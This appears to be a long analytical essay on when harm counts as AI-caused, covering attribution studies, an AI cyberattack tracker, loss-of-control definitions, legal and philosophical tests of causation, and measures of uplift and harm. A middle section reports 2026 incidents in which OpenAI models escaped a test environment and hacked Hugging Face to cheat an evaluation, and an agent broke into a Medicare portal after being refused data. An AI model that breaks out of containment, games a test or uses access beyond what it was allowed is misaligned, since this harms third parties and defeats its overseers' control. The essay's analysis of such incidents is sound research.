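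The 62 in the top row also fits poorly with an autonomy condition. The system in that case only followed orders, and participants thought the user was more of a cause, but they still rated the system well above the middle of the scale. Their judgments of how likely the theft would have been without the system and without the user did not differ significantly.

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, tested a driving aid with even less autonomy, which only warns the driver, by voice or by making the steering wheel vibrate. They gave 746 people stories in which the aid was on or off and the car either crashed or didn't, and asked them to rate responsibility from −100 to 100. When the car crashed, people rated the driver 28 points lower and the aid 47 points higher if the aid was on than if it was off, although they still rated the driver 68 points above the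 aid. The same people mostly described the aid as a tool. In a follow-up, 194 people read about a crash with an aid that the researchers did not describe as AI, and having it on made no significant difference. The study measured responsibility, not strictly causation, but it suggests that calling an aid "AI" leads people to give it some of the blame even when it only warns the driver.

Autonomy can lead people to blame a machine more than they should. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave an autonomous robot more of the blame or credit for a result even if its autonomy had not directly contributed. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read about crashes caused by drivers' mistakes and rated machine drivers higher than human drivers on both blame and causation. A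 forecaster who relies on public opinion to settle the question should therefore expect people to overstate the machine's part when it acted alone, and they may well still see it as part of the cause when it did not act alone.

### What is left of a record of cyberattacks

How much an autonomy condition excludes depends partly on the facts, and for cyberattacks a public tracker, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), now gives a rough answer. The security writer Daniel Miessler introduced it in November 2026 to find out how much attackers really use AI (Miessler 2026, *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*). By November 17 it listed 289 attacks involving AI since January 2023, sorted by how much of the attack the AI ran. It classed 25 as run by AI on its own, 67 as semi-autonomous and 197 as cases in which AI assisted a human.

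| What a rule requires | Attacks it keeps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI ran the attack on its own | 25 | 9% |
| AI ran it on its own or semi-autonomously | 92 | 32% |
| AI helped in any way | 289 | 100% |

The strictest rule removes 264 of the 289 attacks. The hospital attack would be among them if it were real. They do include the January 2024 fraud against the engineering firm Arup, in which criminals used a video call with faked colleagues to get an employee to send them about $25 million. AI made that fraud possible in a fairly plain sense, but people ran it from beginning to end.

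The share of attacks in which AI did attack work itself, alone or semi-autonomously, rose from zero in 2024 (0 of 27) to 16% in 2025 (13 of 80) and 45% in 2026 up to mid-November (79 of 177). The number of attacks in which AI only assisted also rose, from 27 to 67 to 98. An autonomy condition therefore excludes a smaller fraction of attacks each year but a larger number of them.

These figures need some care. The tracker grades each case by its evidence:

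- Confirmed (146 cases): the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attack used AI, and has evidence such as usage logs or recovered prompts.
- Strong (110 cases): a credible security firm or agency infers it from traces, such as code that appears to come from a language model.
- Suspected (33 cases): the evidence is thin or second-hand, or it rests on the attacker's own claim.

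The grades concern whether AI took part, not how much it did alone, so a confirmed case could still have a doubtful autonomy label. Of the attacks, 201 have only one independent publisher each, and Miessler says he has certainly missed some attacks and got others wrong.

The tracker also covers only attacks that somebody wrote up. An attack that an AI ran by itself is more likely to be reported than a scam email that a chatbot polished, so the true share of autonomous attacks may be well below 9%. Autonomous attacks can also be undercounted, because investigators at the victim's end often can't tell whether a person or a program was typing. Part of the rise since 2024, though probably not all of it, could come from people having started to look. Anthropic, which can see how attackers used its own models, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious use between March 2025 and March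 2026 and also concluded that attacks were becoming more autonomous.

Even the 25 attacks might not all meet a strict autonomy condition. The tracker lists attacks in which attackers used AI, so in most of them someone presumably decided to start the attack and then let the software run it. Those attacks meet the condition if "without human direction" means that nobody chose or approved the individual steps, but not if it means that nobody wanted the harm. A forecasting question that just says "autonomous" doesn't specify which meaning applies, and almost the whole count could depend on that choice.

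### The OpenAI intrusions of 2026

Some events now meet an autonomy condition on either reading. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, report that the models did this to cheat on an evaluation. Hugging Face's systems may have held the answers. According to *SEC536*, a SANS Institute course on the security of AI systems, the intrusion lasted about four days and left more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face found and contained it before OpenAI contacted the company. Hugging Face said that the models took no user data, but it rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure as a precaution. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reports that OpenAI's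 chief executive, Sam Altman, called the episode "a significant security incident".

An earlier intrusion came to light later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and messages that the Australian government released. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had documented the event by August 12, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs, and it told the agency responsible on September 10. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. When the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public, he said that at that stage no personal information was believed to have been accessed,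 according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

In both cases the agents chose the means themselves, without any person's approval. Nobody could have stepped in during the Medicare case, because nobody knew about it for weeks. The goals, to do well on a test and to research spending, were still human ones. Neither event was close to being a disaster in the OECD's sense. But both show that an autonomy condition can describe real events, contrary to the old objection that it describes only science fiction. A similar agent that got into a hospital's network could do much more damage than one in a statistics portal.

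People still contributed to these events. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose that investigators look for three sorts of factor behind an agent's incident: how developers built the agent, the circumstances it worked in, and its own errors of understanding or decision. The agent's error is the most immediate cause of the harm, but it arises from the other two factors. In the Medicare case, the first factor was the lack of the safeguards that OpenAI builds into its public models, the second was a flaw in the portal, and the third was the agent's step from a refused request to a break-in. An investigator who blamed only the agent would overlook the lack of safeguards and the portal's flaw, which people could most easily have fixed.

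Legal responsibility for a rogue AI's cyberattack is untested, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). The article quotes Hugging Face's head, Clement Delangue, as wanting a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes. People seem to think that autonomy shifts responsibility without removing it. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, people held the supervisor more responsible when the AI system was supervised than when it was fully autonomous, but held the other potentially liable parties more responsible when it was autonomous.

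### Loss of control

Many people would describe the Hugging Face intrusion as a loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* lists it as the first indication of that risk, alongside a scale of warning levels that runs from normal operation to a fundamental compromise of the means of control. "Loss of control" usually means something narrower than autonomy, though how much narrower depends on who is using the phrase.

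Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions of loss of control and found no agreement. The definitions differ over whether the system must be more intelligent than people or only capable, whether what is lost is control or oversight, and whether people must be unable to get control back. A consensus statement from Singapore requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The intrusion at Hugging Face doesn't meet that standard, because the company contained it in days. A much broader definition, in a bill by the US senators Hawley and Blumenthal, includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". That would seem to cover the assistant that took a stranger off a gym's waitlist.

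Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control by how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" does some harm but causes less economic damage than US agencies use to mark a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction. Both OpenAI intrusions look like deviations. This scheme is more useful than a yes-or-no definition for tracking whether matters are getting worse, because it includes small events without treating them as catastrophes.

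Loss of control is still a poor substitute for an autonomy condition in a rule about disasters. The chemical plant's valve controller responded to the reading it had as its designers intended, and they never meant anyone to approve its settings. It acted with full autonomy of action, but under most of these definitions nobody lost control of it.

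## What makes something a cause

Almost everyone would agree that the chemical plant's valve controller helped cause the 200 deaths in the next town without asking how autonomous it was. A valve that had rusted open would have helped cause them too. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have tried for decades to define what makes one thing a cause of another, mostly using examples about poison, forest fires and broken bottles. Their definitions differ on whether help counts as a cause when an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, which matters a great deal for AI.

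Suppose an attacker wants to release a toxic gas in a railway station and has everything except a working design for the device. An AI model can supply the design, and so can an old technical manual. Let A = 1 if the attacker acts, M = 1 if the model supplies the design, R = 1 if the manual supplies it, and D = 1 if people die. Then

D = A and (M or R)

The story has three versions:

- No manual: the model is the only source.
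- Both used: the attacker works from the model's answer and the manual, each of which contains the complete design.
- Unused manual: the manual is on the attacker's shelf, and the attacker would have opened it if the model had refused. The model answers, so the manual stays shut.

### The but-for test

One old answer is that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. David Hume wrote in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Lawyers call this the but-for test and rely on it in tort law, which decides who must compensate whom for an injury. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi acknowledged the test's "virtual universality" in 1975 (cited in Robertson 2009).

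A factor is a but-for cause of the deaths if removing it, and letting everything else run its course, would have prevented them. If the attacker has no manual, removing the model's answer leaves the attacker without a design, and nobody dies. The model is therefore a cause, and so is the attacker, since an event can have many but-for causes.

Suppose an attacker gets a design from both an AI model and a manual, and either source would have been enough. People would still have died if one of the two had been missing. Neither source therefore passes the but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it, even though the attacker did get the design from these sources. This is called overdetermination, in which two or more factors were each enough for the harm.

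The unused manual is a case of preemption, in which one factor produces the outcome and so keeps a backup from producing it. Without the model's answer, the attacker would have used the manual, so the model fails the test again, even though it was the only source the attacker used. The test would also imply that a shop that sold a murderer a rifle was not a cause of the murder if another shop nearby had one in stock.

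This affects how people record AI incidents. Hoffmann and Frase's framework includes a but-for test, so it would leave out the model whenever the attacker could have found the design in their own library. A regulator deciding whether to restrict the model has good reason to ask the but-for question, which is closely related to uplift. The regulator can learn from the answer what a restriction would have achieved, but not where the design came from.

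In *Causation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1973) kept the but-for idea and repaired it for preemption. He argued that an event is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it, or if a chain of events leads from it to the effect and each depends on the one before. In the case of the unused manual, the chain could run from the model's answer to the finished device to the deaths. Without the model's answer, that particular device would not have existed. If the device had failed on the day, there would have been no time to build another from the manual, so the deaths depended on it. The model is therefore a cause. Lewis declined to discuss cases like the one in which the attacker used both sources, because he lacked "firm naive opinions" about them.

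### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Courts can't decline such cases. Richard Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, proposed that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the idea back to the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whose own test was "largely identical", and to the philosopher J. L. Mackie. The test has three steps:

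1. Take the facts that actually held.
2. Find a set of them that was sufficient for the harm.
3. Remove the factor in question from the set. If what remains is not sufficient, the factor is a cause.

When the attacker used both the model and the manual, the attacker's actions and the design the model supplied were together sufficient for the harm. The attacker's actions alone were not, so the model is a cause, and by the same argument so is the manual. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, call this weak necessity. A factor only has to be necessary to make some set of conditions sufficient, whereas the but-for test requires it to be necessary for the harm itself.

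The unused manual is a harder case because the answer depends on what "sufficient" means. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, explains the difficulty with one of Wright's examples. Paula poisons Victoria's tea and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. Drinking the tea looks sufficient for death only because it is poisoned, so the test seems to make Paula a cause of Victoria's death, even though the shot killed her. Similarly, "the attacker acts" and "the manual is on the shelf" together look sufficient for the deaths in the station, since the attacker would use the manual if the model refused, so the manual would count as a cause even though nobody opened it.

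Wright answers that the poison could have been a cause only if Victoria had been alive when it took effect. He explains in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* that the test requires causal sufficiency, not "mere analytical or empirical sufficiency". Halpern found this too loose. Some people might be immune to the poison, so perhaps the set of conditions must also include the fact that Victoria was not immune, and then the fact that nobody gave her an antidote, and it isn't obvious where to stop.

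Halpern solved this problem by requiring that a set of facts stay sufficient when we hold any other facts of the case fixed. One such fact is that the manual supplied nothing. When we hold that fixed, an attacker with a manual on the shelf doesn't guarantee any deaths, but an attacker with the model's answer still does, so the model is a cause and the manual isn't.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

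Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 that starts from equations like the one for D. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern changed it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). The basic idea is to apply the but-for test to a slightly different course of events. If the attacker had not used the manual, the deaths would have depended on the model's answer, so the answer is a cause even when the attacker used both.

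The hard part is deciding which alternative courses of events to allow, and the 2001 version allowed too many. Suppose a model gives the design to one person, who never builds anything, while a second person builds a device from the manual and kills people. Nobody would call the model a cause. But if the first person had gone ahead and the second had not, the deaths would have depended on the model's answer, and under the 2001 version that was enough to make the model a cause. Hopkins and Pearl exposed the flaw with a story about a prisoner and three gunmen. The 2005 version fixes it by requiring that the harm still follow from the factor when we make only some of the imagined changes. If we remove only the second person, nobody uses the model's answer and nobody dies, so the model is not a cause.

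The 2015 version is simpler. We may not change the other facts at all, only hold some of them as they were. A factor is a cause if:

1. The factor and the harm both occurred.
2. With some set of other facts (possibly none) held as they were, the harm would not have occurred if the factor had been different.
3. No smaller part of the factor passes step 2.

To apply this to the unused manual, the equations have to distinguish owning the manual from using it. Let H = 1 if the manual is on the attacker's shelf, and R = 1 if it supplies the design. The manual supplies the design only if it is on the shelf and the model has not already done so, so R = H and not M. In the actual events, H = 1, M = 1 and R = 0. If we hold R at 0, because the manual in fact supplied nothing, and remove the model's answer, there is no design and D = 0. The model is therefore a cause. Removing the manual from the shelf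 makes no difference, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, so the manual is not a cause.

The 2015 version gives a more awkward answer when the attacker used both the model and the manual. R was 1, so we can't set it to 0, and the deaths depend on the model and the manual together, not on the model alone. The pair is therefore the cause, and the model is only "part of a cause".

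Little follows from calling the model "part of a cause." Halpern points out that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in this version of the definition. The label also changes with the level of detail. Suppose the equations record whether the design came from the model only, from the manual only, or from both. It came from both, so "manual only" was false and we can hold it at false. Without the model's answer, "both" would also become false and the attacker would have no design, so the model now counts as a full cause.

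| Version of the story | But-for test | NESS test | Halpern and Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Halpern, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manual | Model is a cause | Model is a cause | Model is a cause | Model is a cause |
| Both used | Model is not a cause | Model is a cause | Model is a cause | Model is part of a cause |
| Unused manual | Model is not a cause | Model is a cause; on a loose reading, so is the manual | Model is a cause | Model is a cause |

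Halpern concedes that people can show a definition is useful but cannot prove it is the right one. Still, the alternatives to the but-for test agree that the model contributed in every version. They differ mainly over wording and how to treat the manual.

### Where autonomy and sophistication fit

In all of these tests, the only thing that matters about M is how the harm depended on it. The calculation would be the same whether M was an advanced model's answer, a list from a logistic regression, a page from a library book or a stuck valve. Halpern's examples of ordinary causal claims include one that a car's faulty brakes caused an accident, and Lewis's list of events that can be causes includes flashes, impacts and falls. Wright, in *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability*, identifies the core sense of causation with the working of the laws of nature, which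 apply to valves as much as to AI agents.

Someone could add a variable for sophistication to test whether the harm depended on how advanced the system was, but that is a different question from whether the system was a cause. In the hospital attack the harm did not depend on sophistication, since the analyst's points would have worked as well. In the ambulance case it probably did, because a simple program could not have found a way into the dispatch servers by itself. Both systems were causes of the deaths, but the system's sophistication was a cause only in the ambulance case. The same test applies to autonomy. The valve controller's autonomy was one cause of the gas leak if an operator who had to approve its settings would have noticed the drifting sensor.

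Anyone who wants to require autonomy or sophistication therefore needs a reason beyond the definition of a cause. Autonomy does affect responsibility, because it affects which people could have prevented the harm, and so whom we should blame or sue. But this doesn't justify the requirement, because things that nobody could blame often cause harm. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) note that a car engine that doesn't work properly falls short of a standard but "is not guilty of a moral wrong".

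Prediction is a better reason to set the hospital attack aside. Halpern distinguishes claims about particular events, such as "David's smoking gave him cancer", from general claims, such as "smoking causes cancer". Someone who wants to know whether advanced AI tends to cause disasters is asking about a general claim, and can leave out the attack just as someone studying cigarettes would leave out cancers from asbestos. But the scoring model could still have been a cause of the deaths in that attack.

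People who ask for an explanation of an event usually want to know what was different this time, and often they aren't asking for a complete list of causes.

### Causes and background conditions

This interest in what was different leads to a serious objection, which is that the tests count too many things as causes. A fire would not have started without oxygen, so oxygen passes every test, yet we call the match the cause and treat the oxygen as a background condition. Hart and Honoré emphasized this distinction in law. The philosopher Germund Hesslow argued in 1988 that the choice depends on what we compare the event with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* explains that Mackie also held that causes are relative to a field of background conditions. If "AI-caused" means that we would pick out AI as the cause, then perhaps a simple scoring model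 is only a background condition.

Lewis replied that selecting "the" cause is "invidious discrimination" and has nothing to do with whether something is one of the causes. His position is coherent, but it doesn't help much with a headline or a contract, because the people who write those are usually selecting "the" cause.

Halpern and Hitchcock build selection into the definition of a cause. They start from the 2005 version and add a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are. A factor counts as a cause only if there is a situation, at least as normal as what actually happened, in which the factor is absent and the harm doesn't happen. When a lit match starts a fire in a room, the match counts as a cause because a room with oxygen and no lit match is normal. The oxygen doesn't count, because a room with a lit match and no oxygen is very strange. It does count if the fire starts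 in a laboratory chamber that technicians normally keep free of oxygen.

"Normal" here covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen, and Halpern and Hitchcock cite experiments in which rules affect people's causal judgments. Knobe and Fraser told people about a university office where administrative assistants may take pens from the receptionist's desk and professors may not, though both do. A professor and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left for an important message. On a scale from −3 to 3, people's average rating was 2.2 for the statement that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 for the statement that the assistant did, although the problem depended equally on both. When Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment with a scale from 1 to 7, the gap was smaller, at 4.05 against 2.51. When the rules allowed professors to take pens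 too, people no longer rated the professor higher than the assistant.

On this account, whether a routine tool counts as a cause depends on what we treat as normal. Marketing firms score email addresses every day. If we regard such scores as an ordinary part of modern life, the hospital attack without them is less normal than the attack with them, so the scoring model is a background condition. If we ask instead what is normal for a criminal breaking into hospitals, the scores are unusual and the model is a cause.

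Excluding routine factors from the causes of a disaster doesn't support a sophistication condition, because an advanced chatbot that half the office consults every morning is more routine than an obscure regression that one firm built and forgot. It doesn't support an autonomy condition either. Machines have standards of proper functioning, and a chatbot that gets a dose wrong violates them just as a controller that opens the wrong valve does. A rule based on normality would also shrink the count of AI-caused disasters as AI became more common, even if deaths rose.

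The railway station example shows another problem if we suppose there is no manual. If AI models normally refuse to supply weapon designs, a refusal would have been more normal than what happened, so the model's answer is a cause. If models normally supply them, a refusal would have been abnormal, so the answer is not a cause. A well-guarded model that someone tricked would therefore be a cause of the attack, while a model that gave weapon designs to anyone who asked would not.

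Halpern and Hitchcock can avoid this result by appealing to what ought to happen, since a model that gives out weapon designs breaks a rule no matter how often it does so. But they leave open which sense of "normal" should take priority when what usually happens conflicts with what ought to happen. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic (2015)* accepts that normality influences causal judgments but criticizes how they represent it, and introduces norms as a separate notion. That separation seems wise for AI, because common practice often differs greatly from good practice.

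Some people select causes by what they can control rather than by what is abnormal. Halpern and Hitchcock mention an argument by Hitchcock and Knobe that we single out causes to find good targets for corrective action. By that standard, simple tools are fairly good candidates for causes. A firm can restrict access to its scoring model or add a second sensor to a valve controller in an afternoon, but nobody can eliminate criminals.

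The framework also makes causation a matter of degree. The more normal the situation that shows a factor to be a cause, the more inclined we are to name that factor. In the hospital attack, most people would name the attacker first. A malicious act like this makes earlier factors rank lower as causes, but they remain causes. A factor can also rank lower because it is further back in the causal chain. In one of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a lit match ignites a cask of rum on a ship, the ship burns, the insurer Lloyd's loses heavily, and a ruined insurance executive kills himself. The match led to the suicide only because there happened to be rum nearby, more flammable material near the rum, a policy with Lloyd's and an unstable executive. The financial loss ranks higher as a cause of the suicide because it needed only the unstable executive.

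Halpern and Hitchcock stress that how much a cause is weakened depends on how unusual the circumstances must be for the chain to run to its end, rather than on the number of steps. This is a better measure than Summers and Coronado's count of human decisions. An employee who clicks on a link is making a decision, but when an attacker writes to 500 people who are likely to click, we should expect at least one of them to do so.

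### Harm compared with a default

A disaster requires harm as well as a cause, and harm has proved at least as difficult to define. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, combine Halpern's 2015 definition of causation with a utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for a person. An event harms a person if:

- the outcome has a lower utility than a default, which is roughly what the person was entitled to expect, and
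- the event, as opposed to some alternative, caused this outcome and not a better one.

Whether an act harms someone or only fails to do them a favor depends on the default. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one.

The main example is an autonomous car that detects a stationary car ahead. It will hit that car in 8 seconds, but its makers allow the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, and Bob is injured. The example assigns a utility of 1 to no injury, 0.5 to hitting the fence, and 0 to hitting the stationary car. If the default is no injury, the car harmed Bob. It didn't "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob argues that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If he is right, the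 car did strictly harm him, because a better option was available. Bob and the manufacturer agree about what happened but disagree about which alternatives to consider.

The definition does not depend on how the car works. It would apply equally to a human chauffeur or to a spring-loaded device that jerked the wheel. But people can easily disagree about the default, especially when an AI system fails to help. Beckers and colleagues describe a system that is more accurate overall than doctors at reading brain scans but misses one patient's operable tumor, and the patient dies. The family compares the outcome with what a doctor would have found, while the hospital compares it with what patients can expect from the best available policy.

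Over many patients, the choice of default against which harm is measured could determine whether there was a disaster at all. Suppose a diagnostic AI system misses 200 tumors that doctors would have caught and catches 500 that they would have missed. If the default is a doctor's diagnosis in each case, the system has harmed 200 people. If the default is each patient's outcome under the best available policy, it may have harmed nobody.

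The choice of causal test can also change how many deaths are attributed to a cause. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 200 of every 1,000 patients die.

Richens, Beard and Thompson compare each treatment with no treatment and use the but-for test. By their method the first treatment harms nobody, and the second harms 100 of the 200 people it killed, because the other 100 would have died of the disease anyway. Beckers and colleagues compare all the options at once and allow for preemption. By their method the first treatment harms 160 people, because the second would have cured 160 of the 200 who died, and the second harms all 200 people it killed. If an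 AI system had chosen the treatment and a rule required 150 deaths for a disaster, either choice would count as causing a disaster by the method of Beckers and colleagues, but neither would by the method of Richens and colleagues.

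## When a human attacker uses an AI tool

The hospital attack harmed 200 patients, whichever default we choose. People hesitate to call it AI-caused mainly because the attacker knew what the list of scores was for and meant to do damage with it. Many feel that a deliberate choice to do harm makes everything before it irrelevant, and Hart and Honoré turned this feeling into a theory.

### The attacker as the end of the chain

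In *Causation in the Law* (1959), Hart and Honoré describe someone who throws a lit cigarette into the bracken at the edge of a forest. If an ordinary breeze spreads the flames, the smoker caused the forest fire. If the flames are about to die and a second person deliberately pours petrol on them, that person caused the fire and the smoker did not. Both the breeze and the petrol make the fire spread, but the person with the petrol acted freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the facts. Hart and Honoré hold that we normally stop looking for causes when we reach an act of this kind.

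For an AI tool, the argument goes like this:

1. An AI system gives a person something useful for an attack.
2. The person then chooses to attack, under no pressure and knowing what will probably follow.
3. A choice of this kind breaks the causal chain between whatever came before it and the harm.
4. So the person caused the harm, and the AI system only provided an opportunity.

The second premise requires more than a human being somewhere in the sequence. The employee who clicked on the attacker's email also made a choice, but did not know what the link would do, so by Hart and Honoré's standard the click doesn't break the causal chain. Summers and Coronado give that click the same weight as the attacker's decision to lock the systems, because they only count decisions. They model their count on proximate cause, which they sum up with the phrase "but for". Lawyers usually separate proximate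 cause from the "but for" test, and use it to ask whether a contributing factor was close enough to the harm to justify liability. Most lawyers today would discuss an intervening act under proximate cause, which suggests that the act doesn't erase the earlier contribution.

The order of events also matters, because an intervening act must come between the earlier factor and the harm. The hospital attacker decided to lock the systems after the model had produced its scores, so that decision could break the causal chain. Suppose instead that a criminal orders an agent to break into the hospitals, and the agent carries out the whole attack. No human choice comes between the agent's acts and the deaths, so the argument gives no reason to deny that the agent was a cause. The argument might still apply to the company that built the agent, because the criminal's order came between the company's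 work and the deaths. As attackers hand over more work to software, the argument covers fewer cases.

### Foreseeable misuse and shared causes

Courts have long made exceptions to the third premise. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), an English decorator went out to buy wallpaper and left a client's front door unlocked. A thief walked in and took jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the Court of Appeal made the decorator pay because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out. American courts can similarly hold people liable if they lend a gun to someone they know is dangerous.

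The law sometimes protects suppliers. In 2005 the US Congress shielded gun makers and sellers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their products, and some AI laws now have exclusions for human actors who intervene. But the gun industry would probably not have needed a statute if a criminal's free choice always broke the chain of causation.

Hart and Honoré addressed such cases by saying that the decorator is liable for giving the thief an opportunity, which is a weaker relation than causing the theft. This is consistent, and it means that a court holding a supplier liable doesn't prove that the supplier was a cause in their sense. However, it also makes the disagreement largely one about words. Someone who reserves "cause" for the last free choice still needs a word for what the unlocked door contributed, and a definition like the OECD's, which covers harm that an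 AI system leads to "indirectly", appears to include such contributions.

Foreseeability is easier to show for some AI systems than for others. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) notes that leading developers, in reports on their own models, and risk teams at the British and American government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. A developer that tests its model for this danger can hardly call the misuse a surprise. The marketing firm that built the scoring model probably never considered that anyone would use it against a hospital. A court might therefore hold the chatbot company liable but not the marketing firm. That would be a sensible judgment about fault, but it wouldn't establish which software had contributed more to an attack.

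In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and work back to the decisions that allowed it. The Belfer study looks for mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to an attack. This exercise makes sense only if causes other than the terrorist's decision are worth knowing about.

People are used to naming several causes of one attack without excusing the attacker. A history of terrorism in the journal CTC Sentinel (2026) traces modern terrorism partly to dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867, and to the telegraph and the steam-powered printing press. Dynamite does nothing by itself and every bomber chose to light the fuse, but few historians would leave dynamite out of the explanation. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* defines misuse scenarios as those in which human decisions are "the main cause of catastrophe"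 and still treats them as risks from AI. The participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiment seem to have reasoned similarly, since they gave high causal ratings to both the criminal user and the software that followed the criminal's orders.

Hart and Honoré's view gives good guidance on whom to name first. "Criminal kills 200 hospital patients" is a fairer headline than "AI kills 200 hospital patients". But someone deciding whether to restrict a tool, or how much of a rise in attacks to attribute to AI, already knows that criminals are to blame and needs to know how much difference the tool made.

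### Uplift

Uplift is how much a tool raises an attacker's chance of success, or the scale of the harm, over what was possible without it. Let p₁ be the chance of success with the tool and p₀ the chance without it. Then

share of successes owed to the tool = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose 1,000 similar people attempt a certain kind of attack. With the tool, 60 of them (6%) succeed. Without it, 20 (2%) would have succeeded. If those 20 are among the 60, the other 40, or two thirds of the successful attackers, succeeded because of the tool. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate what share of disease cases among exposed people is attributable to the exposure.

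Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. For a successful attacker picked at random from the 60, the probability that the attack would have failed without the tool is the same two thirds. This probability, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, exceeds one half only if p₁ is more than twice p₀, so the tool has to more than double the chance of success. Some American courts have applied this rule to drugs and chemicals, asking for evidence that exposure more than doubled the risk of an illness.

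| Chance without the tool | Chance with the tool | Increase | Share owed to the tool | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 4 points | 67% | yes |
| 4% | 6% | 2 points | 33% | no |
| 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.002 points | 67% | yes |
| 60% | 100% | 40 points | 40% | no |

The last two rows show why the share can't be the only measure. A tool that triples a negligible chance of success passes the doubling rule, although it hardly affects anyone's safety. But if a skilled attacker already has a 60% chance, no tool can pass the rule, even one that makes success certain, because 60% can't be doubled. A regulator should care more about the increase in percentage points, while a court should care more about the share.

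The formula also rests on several assumptions:

- The attackers with and without the tool are alike. If abler people are more likely to use it, part of the gap between 6% and 2% is due to their ability.
- The tool never spoils an attack. Suppose 10 of the 20 who would have succeeded alone trust a wrong answer and fail. Then only 10 of the 60 successes would have happened anyway, and the tool accounts for 50. The formula gives too low a share in this case.
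- The attacker in question is typical. If an investigator learns that the attacker had ten years of relevant training, p₀ was probably well above 2% and the share is lower.
- Success is all or nothing. An attack that the tool brings forward by a year, or makes twice as deadly, counts the same as one it leaves unchanged.

"Without the tool" can mean without one particular tool or without any tool of its kind. Suppose five companies offer equally helpful chatbots, and an attacker who gets a refusal from one tries the next. Removing any one chatbot leaves the chance of success at 6%, so each company can truthfully say that its own product added nothing, but removing all five lowers the chance to 2%. The second comparison is the right one for judging whether AI caused the harm, because the first gives each tool a score of zero even though the five together account for two thirds of the successes.

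In the hospital attack, whether the same simple scoring model probably made the difference depends on how many emails the attacker can send. Suppose each target the attacker chooses using the scores has a 27% chance of clicking, the figure for a billing clerk who has clicked before, and a randomly chosen employee has a 5% chance. If the attacker can write to 500 people, at least one click is all but certain with or without the scores, so the model adds almost nothing to the chance of success and probably didn't make the difference. If the security team blocks the attacker after ten emails, the chance of at least one click is about 96% with the scores and 40% without them, assuming that people click independently. The model then accounts for (96 − 40)/96, or 58%, of the chance of a click, so it probably did make the difference.

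Uplift doesn't replace a definition of cause, because it has the same problem as the but-for test. If the manual the attacker didn't use would have worked just as well, both imply that the AI model played no part in the railway station attack.

### More attempts and larger attacks

So far the tool has changed only the chance that an attempt succeeds. It can also change how many people try and how much harm each success does. If n is the number of attempts, p the chance of success and h the average number of deaths per success, then

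expected deaths = n × p × h

Suppose that without AI there would be 100 attempts, each with a 4% chance of success, and 20 deaths per success, which makes 80 expected deaths. With AI there are 150 attempts, a 6% chance of success and 30 deaths per success, which makes 270. Each factor has risen by only half. AI accounts for one third of each attempt's chance of success, which falls short of "more likely than not", but for 190 of the 270 expected deaths, or 70%. Someone who applies the doubling rule to each attack separately could therefore conclude that AI probably made no difference to any of them, even though most of the expected deaths were due to it.

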